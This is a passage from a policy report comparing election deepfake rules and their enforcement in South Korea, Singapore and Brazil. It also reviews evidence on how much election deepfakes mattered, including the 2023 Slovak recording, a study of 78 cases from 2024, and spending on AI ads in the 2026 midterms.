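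The total was 27 times higher in 2025 than in 2024, but it counts only the deepfakes officials found, so it depends on how hard they looked. A presidential race also gets more attention than a legislative one. Still, the tools had become much easier to use. When the commission warned voters about the ban in April 2025, it mentioned the craze for AI profile pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Such pictures look like cartoons and would probably be legal, but they showed that anyone could now make an image in seconds.

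The commission finds a post, decides that it breaks the law and asks the site to take it down, all without needing a judge's approval. South Korean sites generally comply. At the April 2025 meeting, their self-regulatory body, whose members include Naver and Kakao, promised to cooperate actively.

Foreign platforms comply less often and more slowly. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports commission figures that Jung, a People Power Party member of the Assembly, obtained. They cover all kinds of illegal election posts in the four national elections from 2022 to 2025. Of 251,379 posts, seven in ten broke rules on publishing opinion polls, and 10,898 were deepfakes, which equals the sum of the 2024 and 2025 deepfake totals. Despite the commission's requests, 11,105 posts were still online, some after nearly four years. About a tenth of the posts on Facebook, Instagram and X were still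 online.

South Korean sites took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post, and foreign sites took 13.6. At the foreign average, a deepfake that the commission reported on May 21, 2026 would have stayed up until after the polls opened on June 3. A few very slow cases can raise an average, so the typical post may have come down sooner. But these delays are long for a rule meant to protect the last weeks of a campaign. California's AB 2655 would have given large platforms 72 hours to remove a post.

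People who dispute the commission's decisions have a much longer wait. On April 13, 2020, two days before a general election, the election commission in the city of Daejeon asked the operator of a women's online community to delete three posts. The operator sued. On December 11, 2025, five years and eight months after the request, the Supreme Court set aside the lower court's ruling against the operator and sent the case back for another hearing. The dispute arose under an older provision, Article 82-4, and did not involve deepfakes, but the commission relies on the same kind of request under Article 82-8. For most posts, then, the commission's first decision is in practice final, and the official making it may have only minutes for each post.

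### Four events that could each count as the first

News reports disagree about when South Korea first enforced Article 82-8, mostly because they mean different things by enforcement.

| Date | What happened | To whom | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 29, 2025 | Criminal complaint by the commission | Three operators of YouTube channels | The 90-day ban |
| December 22, 2025 (announced) | Administrative fines of 5 million won each | Two people in North Gyeongsang Province | The labelling duty |
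| February 9, 2026 | Criminal complaint by the commission | Park Seong-jin, a would-be district mayor | False information in a deepfake |
| December 3, 2026 (announced) | Conviction and a fine of 2 million won | The man behind the same video | False information in a deepfake |

The commission filed the 2025 complaint five days before the presidential election. According to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*, the three had allegedly posted images of candidates in prison uniforms, sitting in cells, on online message boards 35 times. They had also allegedly posted ten videos, on channels with many subscribers, in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. The complaint mainly concerned material about Lee and the conservative candidate, Kim Moon-soo.

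Neither kind of material closely fits the American idea of an election deepfake. A picture of a candidate in a cell is a familiar insult, and few voters would have believed that a man they could see campaigning on television was in prison. The newsreaders did not imitate anyone, so a law that protects candidates from false depictions might not cover them. But a fake news bulletin can mislead by making a partisan attack look like journalism. The Korean ban covers such bulletins because it does not require a fake to show any particular person.

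MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes the administrative fines of December 2025 as the first enforcement. The two people fined had failed to label deepfakes about the 2026 local elections, which were still more than five months away, so the 90-day ban did not yet apply. The election commission's local branch imposed the fines itself, and they are not criminal convictions.

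#### Park Seong-jin and the TIME video

Park Seong-jin was seeking the Democratic Party's nomination for mayor of Nam District in Ulsan. In February 2026, he posted a video in the style of a news report that falsely claimed TIME magazine had chosen him as "the person to lead Nam District, Ulsan". AI generated the newsreader's face and voice. The commission filed its complaint on February 9, and Park withdrew from the race two weeks later.

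Korea JoongAng Daily calls this the first report to the police since the deepfake rules began, but that overlooks the three YouTube operators. 이 (2026), in *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*, more precisely calls it the first complaint under the provision that increases the punishment for spreading false information with a deepfake. February 9 was 114 days before the vote, so the 90-day ban could not apply, and the case depended on a false claim.

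The Ulsan District Court fined the would-be candidate 2 million won, or about $1,400. The two people in North Gyeongsang had each paid more than twice that for leaving off a label. Under South Korean law, however, a fine of 1 million won or more for an election offence normally bars a person from running for office for five years.

The case also helps test whether the 90-day ban was necessary. Defamation law would not have covered Park's video because the fake was flattering, and Montana's law might not have covered it either. The Korean court could punish it because it was false and meant to win votes, without needing a rule against realistic AI material as such.

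### Complaints, referrals and indictments

By May 20, 2026, the commission had filed two criminal complaints over deepfakes in the local elections, asked for one investigation and issued 32 warnings. With 8,832 deletion requests, that is about one formal step against a person for every 250 posts. This ratio makes the commission look slightly more lenient than it was, because one account can produce dozens of posts, as the YouTube case shows. Deepfakes were a small part of the commission's work. Yang (2026), in *Election watchdog vows all-out enforcement push in final stretch of local elections*, counts 1,482 election-law cases of all kinds by May 31, including 270 criminal complaints.

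The police investigated more people than the commission reported. They investigated 87 people for illegal campaigning with deepfakes in the 2026 local elections and referred 26 of them to prosecutors, according to final figures in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026). In the 2025 presidential election, they had investigated 26 and referred three. The 87 people were still only about 1% of the 8,192 the police investigated for election offences in 2026.

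South Korean prosecutors generally have six months from election day to bring charges for election crimes, so the deadline for the local elections was December 3, 2026. By then they had indicted 1,947 people, including 138 winning candidates, according to The Korea Daily's *Election Law Violations* (2026). *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명* (윤, 2026) lists 515 people for bribery, 254 for false propaganda and 230 for violence, with no separate line for deepfakes. Since the police handled all election crime in 2026, the number of people charged over deepfakes is probably no higher than the 26 referrals.

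Some deepfake cases are prosecuted under other election rules. In August 2026, the police sought arrest warrants for three former provincial officials and the head of a private company who had worked on the campaign of Park Wan-su, the People Power Party's candidate for governor of South Gyeongsang. They were suspected of recruiting someone to make deepfake videos and providing pay and lodging (정, 2026, *전 경남도 공무원 등 '선거법 위반' 구속영장*). On December 2, prosecutors indicted ten people in the case. Nine are charged with giving or taking money for promotional videos, and three with interfering in an election as public officials (정, 2026, *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져*). This may be the largest deepfake case of the election, but the charges rest on old rules about money and official neutrality. Prosecutors in New Hampshire also used older laws after the Biden robocall, because the state had no law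 on election deepfakes at the time.

### 440 officials, a detector and private chats

Since December 2025, the commission has had a team of 440 people working on false information and defamation. No American state regulator covered in this report has a comparable team. The Korean commission searches for violations itself, while regulators in Colorado and Montana wait for a complaint.

In April 2025, the commission described three stages of checking. Staff first watch and listen for signs of AI, then run suspicious items through software, and finally ask AI experts. For the 2026 elections, it also used Aegis, a detection program from the National Forensic Service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the commission increasingly depended on the program because people could no longer tell many fakes from real footage by eye.

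The Interior Ministry also worked with the forensic service on a detection model for these elections, and put its accuracy at about 92%. The model examines the overall flow of a video and looks for traces of manipulation in areas such as the face. Because most campaign footage is real, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than caught fakes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 clips are AI-made and the model is right 92% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 460 fakes and wrongly flag 760 genuine clips. Having staff pick out suspicious items first reduces this problem, because a larger share of the clips the software checks are then fake. The experts can catch some of the remaining errors, but they cannot examine hundreds of posts a day with much care.

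Detection software suits the 90-day ban because it can estimate whether AI made a video, which is a large part of the legal question. It would be far less useful under a statute that depends on whether a fake is satire or likely to harm someone.

Officials have little access to private messages, and the commission acknowledges that it has trouble finding deepfakes in group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app. Its totals therefore cover public posts, and a determined campaign could avoid being counted by moving its worst material to private chats. The public posts officials find most easily often come from people who didn't think they had anything to hide.

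### Fan posts and the constitutional challenge

Officials say those people often ask, "Why are you interfering with posts that were simply made out of fan support?" But in its April 2025 warning, the commission explained that a voter who makes a deepfake image or a cloned voice of a favourite candidate and posts it with words of support commits a crime. So does a voter who makes one to argue that a candidate should lose.

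Article 82-8 sets the same penalties for trivial and serious deepfakes. On May 13, 2026, someone posted an AI-generated photograph of a man seen from behind, carrying shopping through a traditional market in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket. He resembled Cho Kuk, the party's candidate in a parliamentary by-election, whose campaign denied making the image. Thousands of people saw it. If a supporter made it to help Cho, it was probably illegal, even though it only showed a politician shopping. In a more serious case, Lee's campaign said in April 2025 that it had learned of a deepfake that appeared to show him swearing at his wife.

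Some politicians object that AI video is cheap and that the ban takes it away in the 90 days before an election, when candidates with little money most need it. They also doubt that officials can police everything supporters make. The commission would presumably reply that these candidates can still use AI to write speeches or draw cartoons, because the ban covers only what looks or sounds real.

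Open Net Korea challenged Article 82-8 in the Constitutional Court on October 1, 2025. Its complaint relies on the court's rule against excessive restriction, which is roughly equivalent to strict scrutiny in the United States. The group argues that the existing crime of publishing false information already covers harmful deepfakes, so Article 82-8 mainly adds harmless ones. Its examples of what the ban could cover include satire, a candidate's own presentation of policies, a reconstruction of a real event that nobody filmed, a voter who campaigns behind a virtual face for fear of reprisals, and a video edited to show better weather.

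Open Net's satire example is weaker than its others, because a joke that nobody could take for real is outside the definition, at least on paper. Its strongest examples are labelled videos and videos that a candidate makes of herself. The Assembly adopted a label rule for the period before the last 90 days, so it can hardly argue that it had no milder option. It could argue that labels fail when people crop them out or scroll past them, but it would need evidence. Open Net's claim that the ban is "unprecedented anywhere in the world" goes too far, because Singapore and Brazil also have bans. Its description of the ban as hasty has more support, since the committee moved from labels to prohibition and the Assembly voted within about seven weeks.

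The court seems not to have ruled on the complaint by early December 2026, but it hinted at its attitude on November 26, when it struck down an old rule against distributing documents that might influence an election in the 180 days before the vote. 장 (2026) notes in *‘과잉금지 원칙’ 꺼내든 헌재… 정치적 표현의 자유 영역 넓혔다* that the decision concerns the law before a 2023 amendment and leaves the current 120-day rule in place. The decision helps Open Net because both the document rule and Article 82-8 prohibit a type of campaign material regardless of what it says. The government can answer that the Article 82-8 ban is half as long, at 90 days, and that leaflets, unlike deepfakes, do not make voters think they have seen something happen.

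The court can declare a law incompatible with the constitution but keep it in force until a set date to give the Assembly time to rewrite it, an option American judges lack or seldom use. Jung has made the most specific promise of new legislation so far, which is to make foreign platforms follow South Korean election law more strictly. That would speed up deletions without changing what counts as illegal. The next general election is due in April 2028, and its 90-day window opens that January.

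## Singapore and Brazil: a campaign-period ban and rules rewritten for each election

Singapore and Brazil, like South Korea, ban certain fakes of candidates, even labeled ones, but they time their rules differently. Singapore's ban starts only when the government calls an election. In Brazil, a court revises the campaign rules before each vote and must finish by March 5 of the election year.

### Singapore's four tests

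Singapore's Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act on October 15, 2024, 36 days after the government introduced it on September 9. Both the ruling People's Action Party and the opposition supported it. According to The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025), the law took effect on January 22, 2025.

The prime minister could choose the date of the next general election, as long as it took place by November 2025. Unlike American legislators, who can't move their election, the government could therefore wait until its own law was in force before calling one. The writ of election, the formal order that starts the process, came on April 15, 83 days after the law took effect.

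Under Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024), publishing an item during the election period is a crime if it meets four tests:

- It is online election advertising, meaning online material that people can reasonably regard as intended to help or hurt a candidate or party.
- Someone generated or manipulated it by digital means, which include AI but also older tools such as Photoshop.
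- It shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

The bill's own examples are strict. They treat inserting a long pause between two sentences that a candidate really spoke as misrepresentation, along with making a genuine speech about public housing, given on vacant land, appear to take place at a temple. On that reading, the law would probably cover an edit like the slowed-down Pelosi clip of 2019.

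In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (Teo, 2024), the minister for digital development and information explained to Parliament why it is enough for "some" people to believe a fake. She said that most people find it absurd that the prime minister would give investment tips on social media, but that members had all met residents who fell for such scams.

Labelling a fake does not make it lawful, because voters may overlook the label and people can remove it before reposting. The candidate's consent does not make it lawful either. The Online Citizen's *Singapore passes law banning false digital depictions of election candidates* (2024) reports that Gerald Giam of the opposition Workers' Party asked whether a candidate could use AI to deliver a script that the candidate had approved, since parties with less money than the ruling party might benefit from cheap video.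 Teo said no, because the candidate "did not actually stand in front of a camera" and say the words. Her answer fits the law's wording, but it doesn't explain whom an approved and accurately labelled message would harm.

The Singaporean ban is still narrower than South Korea's. *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (Teo, 2024) reports that ministers considered a temporary ban on all political deepfakes and decided they did not need one. A campaign may use AI to improve a background or draw a cartoon. The law also protects only candidates, so it does not cover a fake video of a pop star endorsing one. Two members of Parliament asked about such endorsements, and Teo replied that nobody could say how influential a person would have to be to qualify for protection. The AI newsreaders in South Korea's first criminal complaint would be lawful in Singapore unless the bulletin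 also included a realistic fake of a candidate.

A person who publishes a banned item faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. Prosecutors do not have to prove an intent to deceive. The accused has a defence if they prove that they did not know the item was false and had no reason to think so. In Minnesota, the state bears the burden of proof on this point. The Singapore law exempts private messages between individuals and news from authorised agencies, but large chat groups that anyone can join count as public.

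### Declarations and removal orders

The ban runs from the issue of the writ to the close of polls, a period that lasted 18 days in 2025. Members from both sides asked for a longer ban. Teo agreed with their concern but answered that the ban's start cannot be counted back from polling day, because the date is not known until the writ is issued. South Korea had the same problem with its snap election in 2025.

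Between the writ and nomination day, the law protects only people who have paid their election deposit and agreed to let the Elections Department publish their names. A party that keeps a candidate secret until nomination day leaves that candidate unprotected until then.

A candidate who finds a fake files an online request with the returning officer, the official who conducts the election, and declares that the content is false. Officials then use detection software to check whether it was manipulated. If they are satisfied that it was, the returning officer can order the person who posted it to take it down, or order a platform or internet provider to block it in Singapore. The government expects compliance within hours. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million, and anyone else who disobeys faces the same penalties as someone who publishes a fake.

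This procedure relies heavily on the candidate's word, so candidates may be tempted to call a genuine but embarrassing recording fake. California's civil-liberties groups had raised the same danger in 2019. In Singapore, a candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration can be fined up to S$2,000, barred from office and stripped of a seat already won. These penalties deter false declarations only if someone can prove the lie, and Teo conceded that the government is unlikely to have all the evidence about what a candidate said in private.

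People who think the returning officer was wrong to remove their post can send evidence and, if that fails, ask a court to review the decision. He Ting Ru (2024), in *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*, supported the law on behalf of the Workers' Party but asked how an appeal would work when experts disagree about whether a recording is real. Teo described both steps but gave no deadline for either. With only 18 days between the writ and the vote, a court would probably rule too late to restore a post before the vote.

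### The general election of May 2025

Channel NewsAsia found 73 AI-generated videos about the election on TikTok between April 15 and 19, compared with 64 in the month before the writ. According to Connected to India's *Surge in AI videos on Singapore GE2025 raises concerns*, up to 11 of the 73 may have broken the new law because they contained manipulated images of prospective candidates. The most popular of these, with more than 70,000 plays, showed an AI-generated portrait of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong while a synthetic voice correctly announced in Thai that Parliament had been dissolved. Many of the other videos were plainly jokes that showed politicians in football kit or imperial robes.

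No order to remove a deepfake of a candidate seems to have become public in Singapore. Because the government had promised to tell voters about orders it issued, this is stronger evidence that there were none than it would be elsewhere.

Election officials did use a power that the Act had widened, but against foreign election advertising. Singapore bans foreigners from publishing such advertising, and the 2024 bill allowed removal orders to enforce that ban. On April 25, the Ministry of Home Affairs and the Elections Department announced orders to Meta to block several Facebook posts (MHA, 2025). The authors they named were two Malaysian politicians and an Australian who had given up Singaporean citizenship. One post backed a candidate, and another accused Malay-Muslim members of Parliament of failing their community. The ministry said the posts urged people to vote along racial and religious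 lines, but it did not allege that any of the content was faked.

Other suspicious activity fell outside the deepfake ban. More than 20 fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram attacked candidates and parties, and many reportedly used AI-generated pictures of people who looked like ordinary Singaporeans rather than candidates. The digital ministry, MDDI (2025), later told Parliament that it had not asked for any content to be removed over inauthentic accounts but had worked with Meta, which acted under its own rules.

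After the vote, Teo said Singapore had largely avoided a surge in malicious deepfakes and that most AI content had been light-hearted, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister*. *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) reports a survey of 2,071 voters in which 64.3% said they had rarely or never come across AI-manipulated content during the campaign. The paper suggests that the Act may have deterred people, that there may have been little abuse to deter, or that voters may have failed to recognise what they saw. The survey can't separate these explanations, and there is no comparable survey of a Singaporean election with the same technology but without the law.

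### Who decides in Singapore

The main objection to the Act is that officials may not apply it equally. Bryan Lim of the opposition Singapore Democratic Party raised this doubt, though he accepted the Act's purpose. The Online Citizen's *SDP vice-chairman raises concerns over election advertising law amid upcoming elections* (2024) quotes him as saying that elections "will never be free and fair" as long as the Elections Department is under the Prime Minister's Office.

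Critics point to an older law, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA), which lets ministers order corrections and removals of false statements. Ministers had told Parliament that its main targets would be large platforms, bots and foreign operations. By March 2026 the government had used it in 89 cases, mostly against politicians, independent media and activists, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026). The Online Citizen has received POFMA orders, so it isn't a neutral observer, but Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025) also describes the law as a means of silencing opposition politicians and the press. Freedom House's *Singapore* adds that the country's legal framework allows some pluralism but holds back the growth of opposition parties.

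Teo replied that the 2024 Act treats every candidate alike. The period and the tests are the same for all, and officials do not consider whether a fake helps or hurts the person shown. This safeguard also avoids the viewpoint problem that helped to defeat Montana's law. Petir's *Elections in the era of deepfakes*, published by the ruling party, presents the law as protection for candidates of any party. But officials could still enforce it unevenly, because they choose which reports to pursue and how quickly, and they can act without a candidate's declaration if they have other evidence. No deepfake orders have been published so far, so no one can yet judge whether they favour the ruling party.

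He Ting Ru was also concerned that the exemption for authorised news agencies could create a two-tier media landscape. Teo answered that news outlets must be able to show a fake to warn people about it. That justifies an exemption for reporting, but not one that depends on government authorisation. A blogger who reposts a fake to debunk it has no such exemption, though the post might not count as election advertising.

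The short window also means that the ban does not apply for most of the political calendar. From January 2026, YouTube carried AI-generated videos in Chinese claiming that Wong was about to lose power. Reporters found nearly 300 videos in the wider campaign, seven in ten of them about Wong. The 2024 Act did not apply because there was no election. The government could have used POFMA but declined, because YouTube had removed most of the accounts and Teo thought Singaporeans would see that the claims were invented. New channels soon replaced the old ones.

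In 2024, Teo promised a code of practice that would make platforms deal with manipulated content all year, and aimed to issue it in 2025. When a Workers' Party member asked about political deepfakes in May 2026, MDDI (2026) cited public education, POFMA and a law on online crime, but did not mention the code.

### Brazil's deadline of March 5

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, organises national elections, decides disputes about them and writes detailed campaign rules as resolutions. A 1997 federal elections law requires it to issue the rules for each election by March 5 of the election year. According to a vote published by the TSE, the court must hold a public hearing first, and it may not restrict rights or create penalties that the statute doesn't contain.

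Brazilians vote every second October, alternating between municipal and general elections, so the judges must review the rules every two years. They amend a resolution from 2019 instead of writing a new one, and any rule they don't change stays in force.

The deadline falls seven months before the vote. The judges approved their first rules on deepfakes on February 27, 2024, 222 days before that year's municipal elections. They approved the next set on March 2, 2026, 216 days before the October 4 general election. O Popular reports that campaign advertising began on August 16, so parties had more than five months to learn the new rules.

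The drafting can still be hurried. The 2026 hearings opened on February 3, and the court voted 27 days later. TSE's *Contribuições SRE*, a table of public submissions on the advertising rules and the court's answers, is 232 pages long.

### The deepfake ban of 2024

According to MundoCoop, the judges made the 2024 rules on AI because Congress had not acted. It adds that AI had not been a concern at the previous election.

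The ban covers synthetic audio and video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to harm or favour a candidacy. It applies whether the person is living, dead or fictional, and even if they consent, so candidates may not use such synthetic versions of themselves. The ban does not cover still pictures, but a separate provision prohibits any fabricated or manipulated content that spreads plainly false claims and could damage the election.

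Other AI-made material only needs a label. In the text published by TSE (2024), the labeling requirement covers synthetic content that creates, replaces, omits, merges or changes the speed of images or sounds. The campaign has to state clearly that the content was fabricated or manipulated and name the technology used. Congresso em Foco reports that campaigns also have to identify chatbots and avatars.

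These provisions can conflict. One allows a labelled avatar to speak for a campaign, but the other bans synthetic videos of fictional people made to favour a candidate, which includes such an avatar. As worded, the ban applies even if nobody could mistake the video for real. Electoral-law scholars writing in Migalhas complain that people now confuse generative AI in general with deepfakes, and want the court to list the prohibited conduct more precisely. Singapore's law avoids most of this problem because it covers only realistic content.

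A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose their registration or, after winning, their office. Under Minnesota's law, a candidate can also lose their office, but only after a criminal conviction.

The resolution also makes platforms share liability if they do not immediately remove certain content during the election period, including AI material that breaks the rules. This went further than Brazil's 2014 internet law, under which a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it ignored a court order. Critics argued that the electoral court had contradicted a statute. The Supreme Court weakened their argument in June 2025, when it ruled that this liability provision of the 2014 law was partly unconstitutional.

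### What changed for October 2026

The main addition was a ban that runs from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. During that period, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reports that the judges adopted the ban unanimously. For the first round on Sunday, October 4, it began on Thursday, October 1.

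According to Showmetech, the court wanted to prevent a "last-minute bombshell", a fake released too late for anyone to answer. Deepfake audio and video of candidates were already illegal at all times, so the new rule mostly affects material that was lawful until then, such as a labelled AI-made picture. The rule is also easier to apply, because a judge on the eve of an election has to decide only whether the item is new, whether AI made or altered it, and whether it features a candidate or public figure, not whether it is false or harmful.

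Smaller amendments dealt with gaps in the 2024 text. The labelling duty had applied to content made with AI, and the TSE's version for 2026 adds "or equivalent technology", which makes the rule harder to escape by switching tools. Another TSE text requires platforms that sell promotion for political posts to provide a field where advertisers declare the use of AI. Platforms must immediately remove any item that breaks the labelling rule or the 72-hour ban, either on their own initiative or on a judge's order.

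| | Singapore | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule | Parliament | The electoral court |
| When it applies | From the writ to the close of polls | To all campaign advertising, with a stricter rule from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after |
| Who must appear in the fake | A candidate | Anyone, including a fictional person |
| Must it be realistic? | Yes | No |
| Who can order removal | The returning officer | A judge; platforms must also act themselves |
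| Heaviest penalty for a candidate who uses a fake | 12 months in prison | Loss of registration or office |

*Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), written for three Brazilian research and free-expression groups, describes the revision as a mix of important advances and problems.

### How Brazilian courts enforce the rules

South Korea's election commission searches for deepfakes and publishes totals. In Brazil, candidates, parties and prosecutors bring cases to electoral judges, whose rulings can be appealed to one of 27 regional courts and then to the TSE. Anyone counting deepfake cases there has to collect the decisions court by court. *Construindo Consensos*, from IDP, a law school in Brasília, does this for the regional courts' 2024 rulings. One of its central ideas is the "electorally indifferent", meaning speech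 that has too little to do with an election for an electoral court to judge. Under that doctrine, a joke video about a politician may fall outside the court's power, even though the deepfake ban has no exception for satire.

With so many judges, similar videos can get different rulings. The 2026 resolution therefore tells lower-court judges to follow the TSE's collective decisions in certain disputes, including attacks on the voting system, and to consult a repository of past rulings. It is not yet clear how often judges used the 72-hour ban that October.

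The heaviest penalty depends on a precedent older than the deepfake rules. On election day in October 2018, Fernando Francischini, a candidate for the state assembly of Paraná, claimed in a live Facebook video that voting machines were rigged. He won a seat, but on October 28, 2021, the TSE removed him from office by six votes to one. The judges held that the law against misuse of "means of communication" covered social media. Supreme Court justice Nunes Marques restored the seat in June 2022, but a panel of that court overruled him within days.

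The case did not involve AI, but it established that a candidate can lose office for a falsehood told online. The companion resolution that TSE (2026) published in March, signed by the same Nunes Marques, applies that idea to AI. It classes unlawful synthetic content as misuse of the means of communication and, depending on the circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power. The penalty can be slow, however. The ruling against Francischini came three years after the vote, when most of his four-year term was over.

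### A court that judges its own rules

Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, writes the rule, organises the election and hears the final electoral appeal from people accused of breaking it. In the United States, by contrast, the judges who blocked deepfake laws had no part in writing them. TSE decisions can be appealed to Brazil's Supreme Court on constitutional grounds, but three of the TSE's seven members also sit on that court.

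Critics' best legal argument is that the 1997 law bars the court from restricting rights, so it is hard to see how the court can ban a labelled video that a candidate made of herself. The court's answer begins with the powers cited in TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024). One of them is article 57-J of the same 1997 law, which Congress added in 2017. It requires the court to regulate online campaigning according to the technology available at each election, so Congress itself asked for regular updates. The court can also say that it did not invent the penalty, since the law already allowed judges to remove candidates for abuse of power.

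Those replies are convincing for labels and deceptive fakes but weaker for harmless deepfakes, because an instruction to keep up with technology doesn't clearly authorise a ban on content that deceives nobody. Some of those affected by the rules are content with the arrangement. Eduardo Lopes, who represents the broadcasters' association Abratel, told Itabira Online that the court was using its available instruments effectively in the absence of a specific law.

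The March deadline is meant to stop the court from changing the rules during a campaign, but it has not always done so. On October 20, 2022, ten days before the presidential runoff, the TSE adopted a resolution that let it order platforms to remove false claims about the election within two hours. Before the runoff, the Supreme Court rejected the prosecutor general's request to suspend the resolution.

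## What election deepfakes did and what labels do: the evidence

Election deepfake laws are based on the assumption that the fakes deceive enough voters to matter. Disclosure laws, the most common kind in the United States, also depend on the assumption that labels reduce the harm. When most states legislated in 2024, there was little evidence for either assumption, and the best-known example of harm came from Slovakia.

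### The Slovak recording of 2023

On September 28, 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio recording spread on Facebook. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both quickly denied the conversation had happened, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that the recording was AI-generated.

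The recording came out in the 48 hours before the vote, when Slovak media and politicians are supposed to stay silent about the election, so it was hard to rebut. At the time, Facebook's policy on manipulated media covered only video, as Texas's 2019 law does.

Progressive Slovakia won about 18% of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, which won about 23%. Some commentators concluded that the deepfake recording had swung the election. Two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, but their respondents voted after the recording had spread, so the gap between the polls and the count can't measure its effect. To change which party came first, the recording would have had to make about 2.5% of all voters switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or about 5% leave Progressive Slovakia for other parties or stay home. In a 2024 article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation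 Review*, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik put more weight on Slovaks' existing distrust of institutions and on politicians who spread false claims.

Nobody can rule out that the recording cost Šimečka some votes. But it is weak evidence that a deepfake decided the election.

### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether the maker of each one meant to deceive people and, if so, estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI.

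They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. These included parodies, chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, and campaigns that used AI openly to improve their material. One California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages to voters and had a clone of his voice read them out. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses, leaving 35 attempts at political deception.

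Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have made something similar to each deceptive item for a few hundred dollars at most. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 US election, found seven times as many fakes made without AI as with it. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict that his opponent, Narendra Modi, would win. Colorado's law, which applies only to generative AI, would not cover an edit like that.

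Kapoor and Narayanan argue that demand matters more than supply, because people's acceptance of a fake depends more on whether it fits what they already believe than on how polished it is. More and better fakes would therefore mostly reach people who already agree with them. They expected this to hold even as the technology improved, but thought their argument applied best to close races in polarised countries. It seems weaker for a party primary or a state legislative race, where voters may know little about the candidates and can't rely on party loyalty to judge a claim.

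The study also has limits as a measure of harm. WIRED could record only the fakes that somebody had noticed. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries. The study classified what the makers intended but didn't measure how many voters believed the fakes. It may also underrate how much a low price matters. The magician who cloned Joe Biden's voice for the New Hampshire robocall said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Having to find an impersonator and pay a few hundred dollars would put some people off.

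Other evidence from 2024 supports their main finding. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. But Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who tracked political deepfakes that year, thought they had helped stir up hostility between the parties and entrench misleading impressions of candidates, which a fake can do even if nobody believes it is real.

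Makers of political content may also have limited how they used AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, because they wanted to reduce legal and reputational risks. The new deepfake laws may have added to the legal risks, but defamation law creates them too. PolitiFact describes another study, from November 2025, in which campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the media and the public to react badly. By the 2026 midterms, many campaigns were no longer wary.

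### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

The most careful count of AI-made political ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track campaign advertising. The group published its first count in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and its second in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

In October, the press reported that campaigns had spent $137 million on AI ads. The figure comes from a third release, the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), which covers campaign spending through October 11. Greenwood (2026) details the count in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections.

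| Date of release, 2026 | May 28 | September 4 | October 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ads identified | 33 | 164 | 220 |
| Spending on them | $19.7 million | just under $80 million | $137 million |
| Share of ads from Republican sponsors | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| Share of ads from Democratic sponsors | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Share of ads with an AI disclaimer | 48% | 31% | 27% |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) takes the $187 million, a total for the whole campaign, from an article by Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute. The total probably continues the Wesleyan count. Deck puts it at more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which fits Wesleyan's finding of less than $50,000 in that election cycle. Deck also reports that Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads, well above Wesleyan's 81% in October. Either the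 last ads came almost entirely from Republicans, or the two percentages measure different things.

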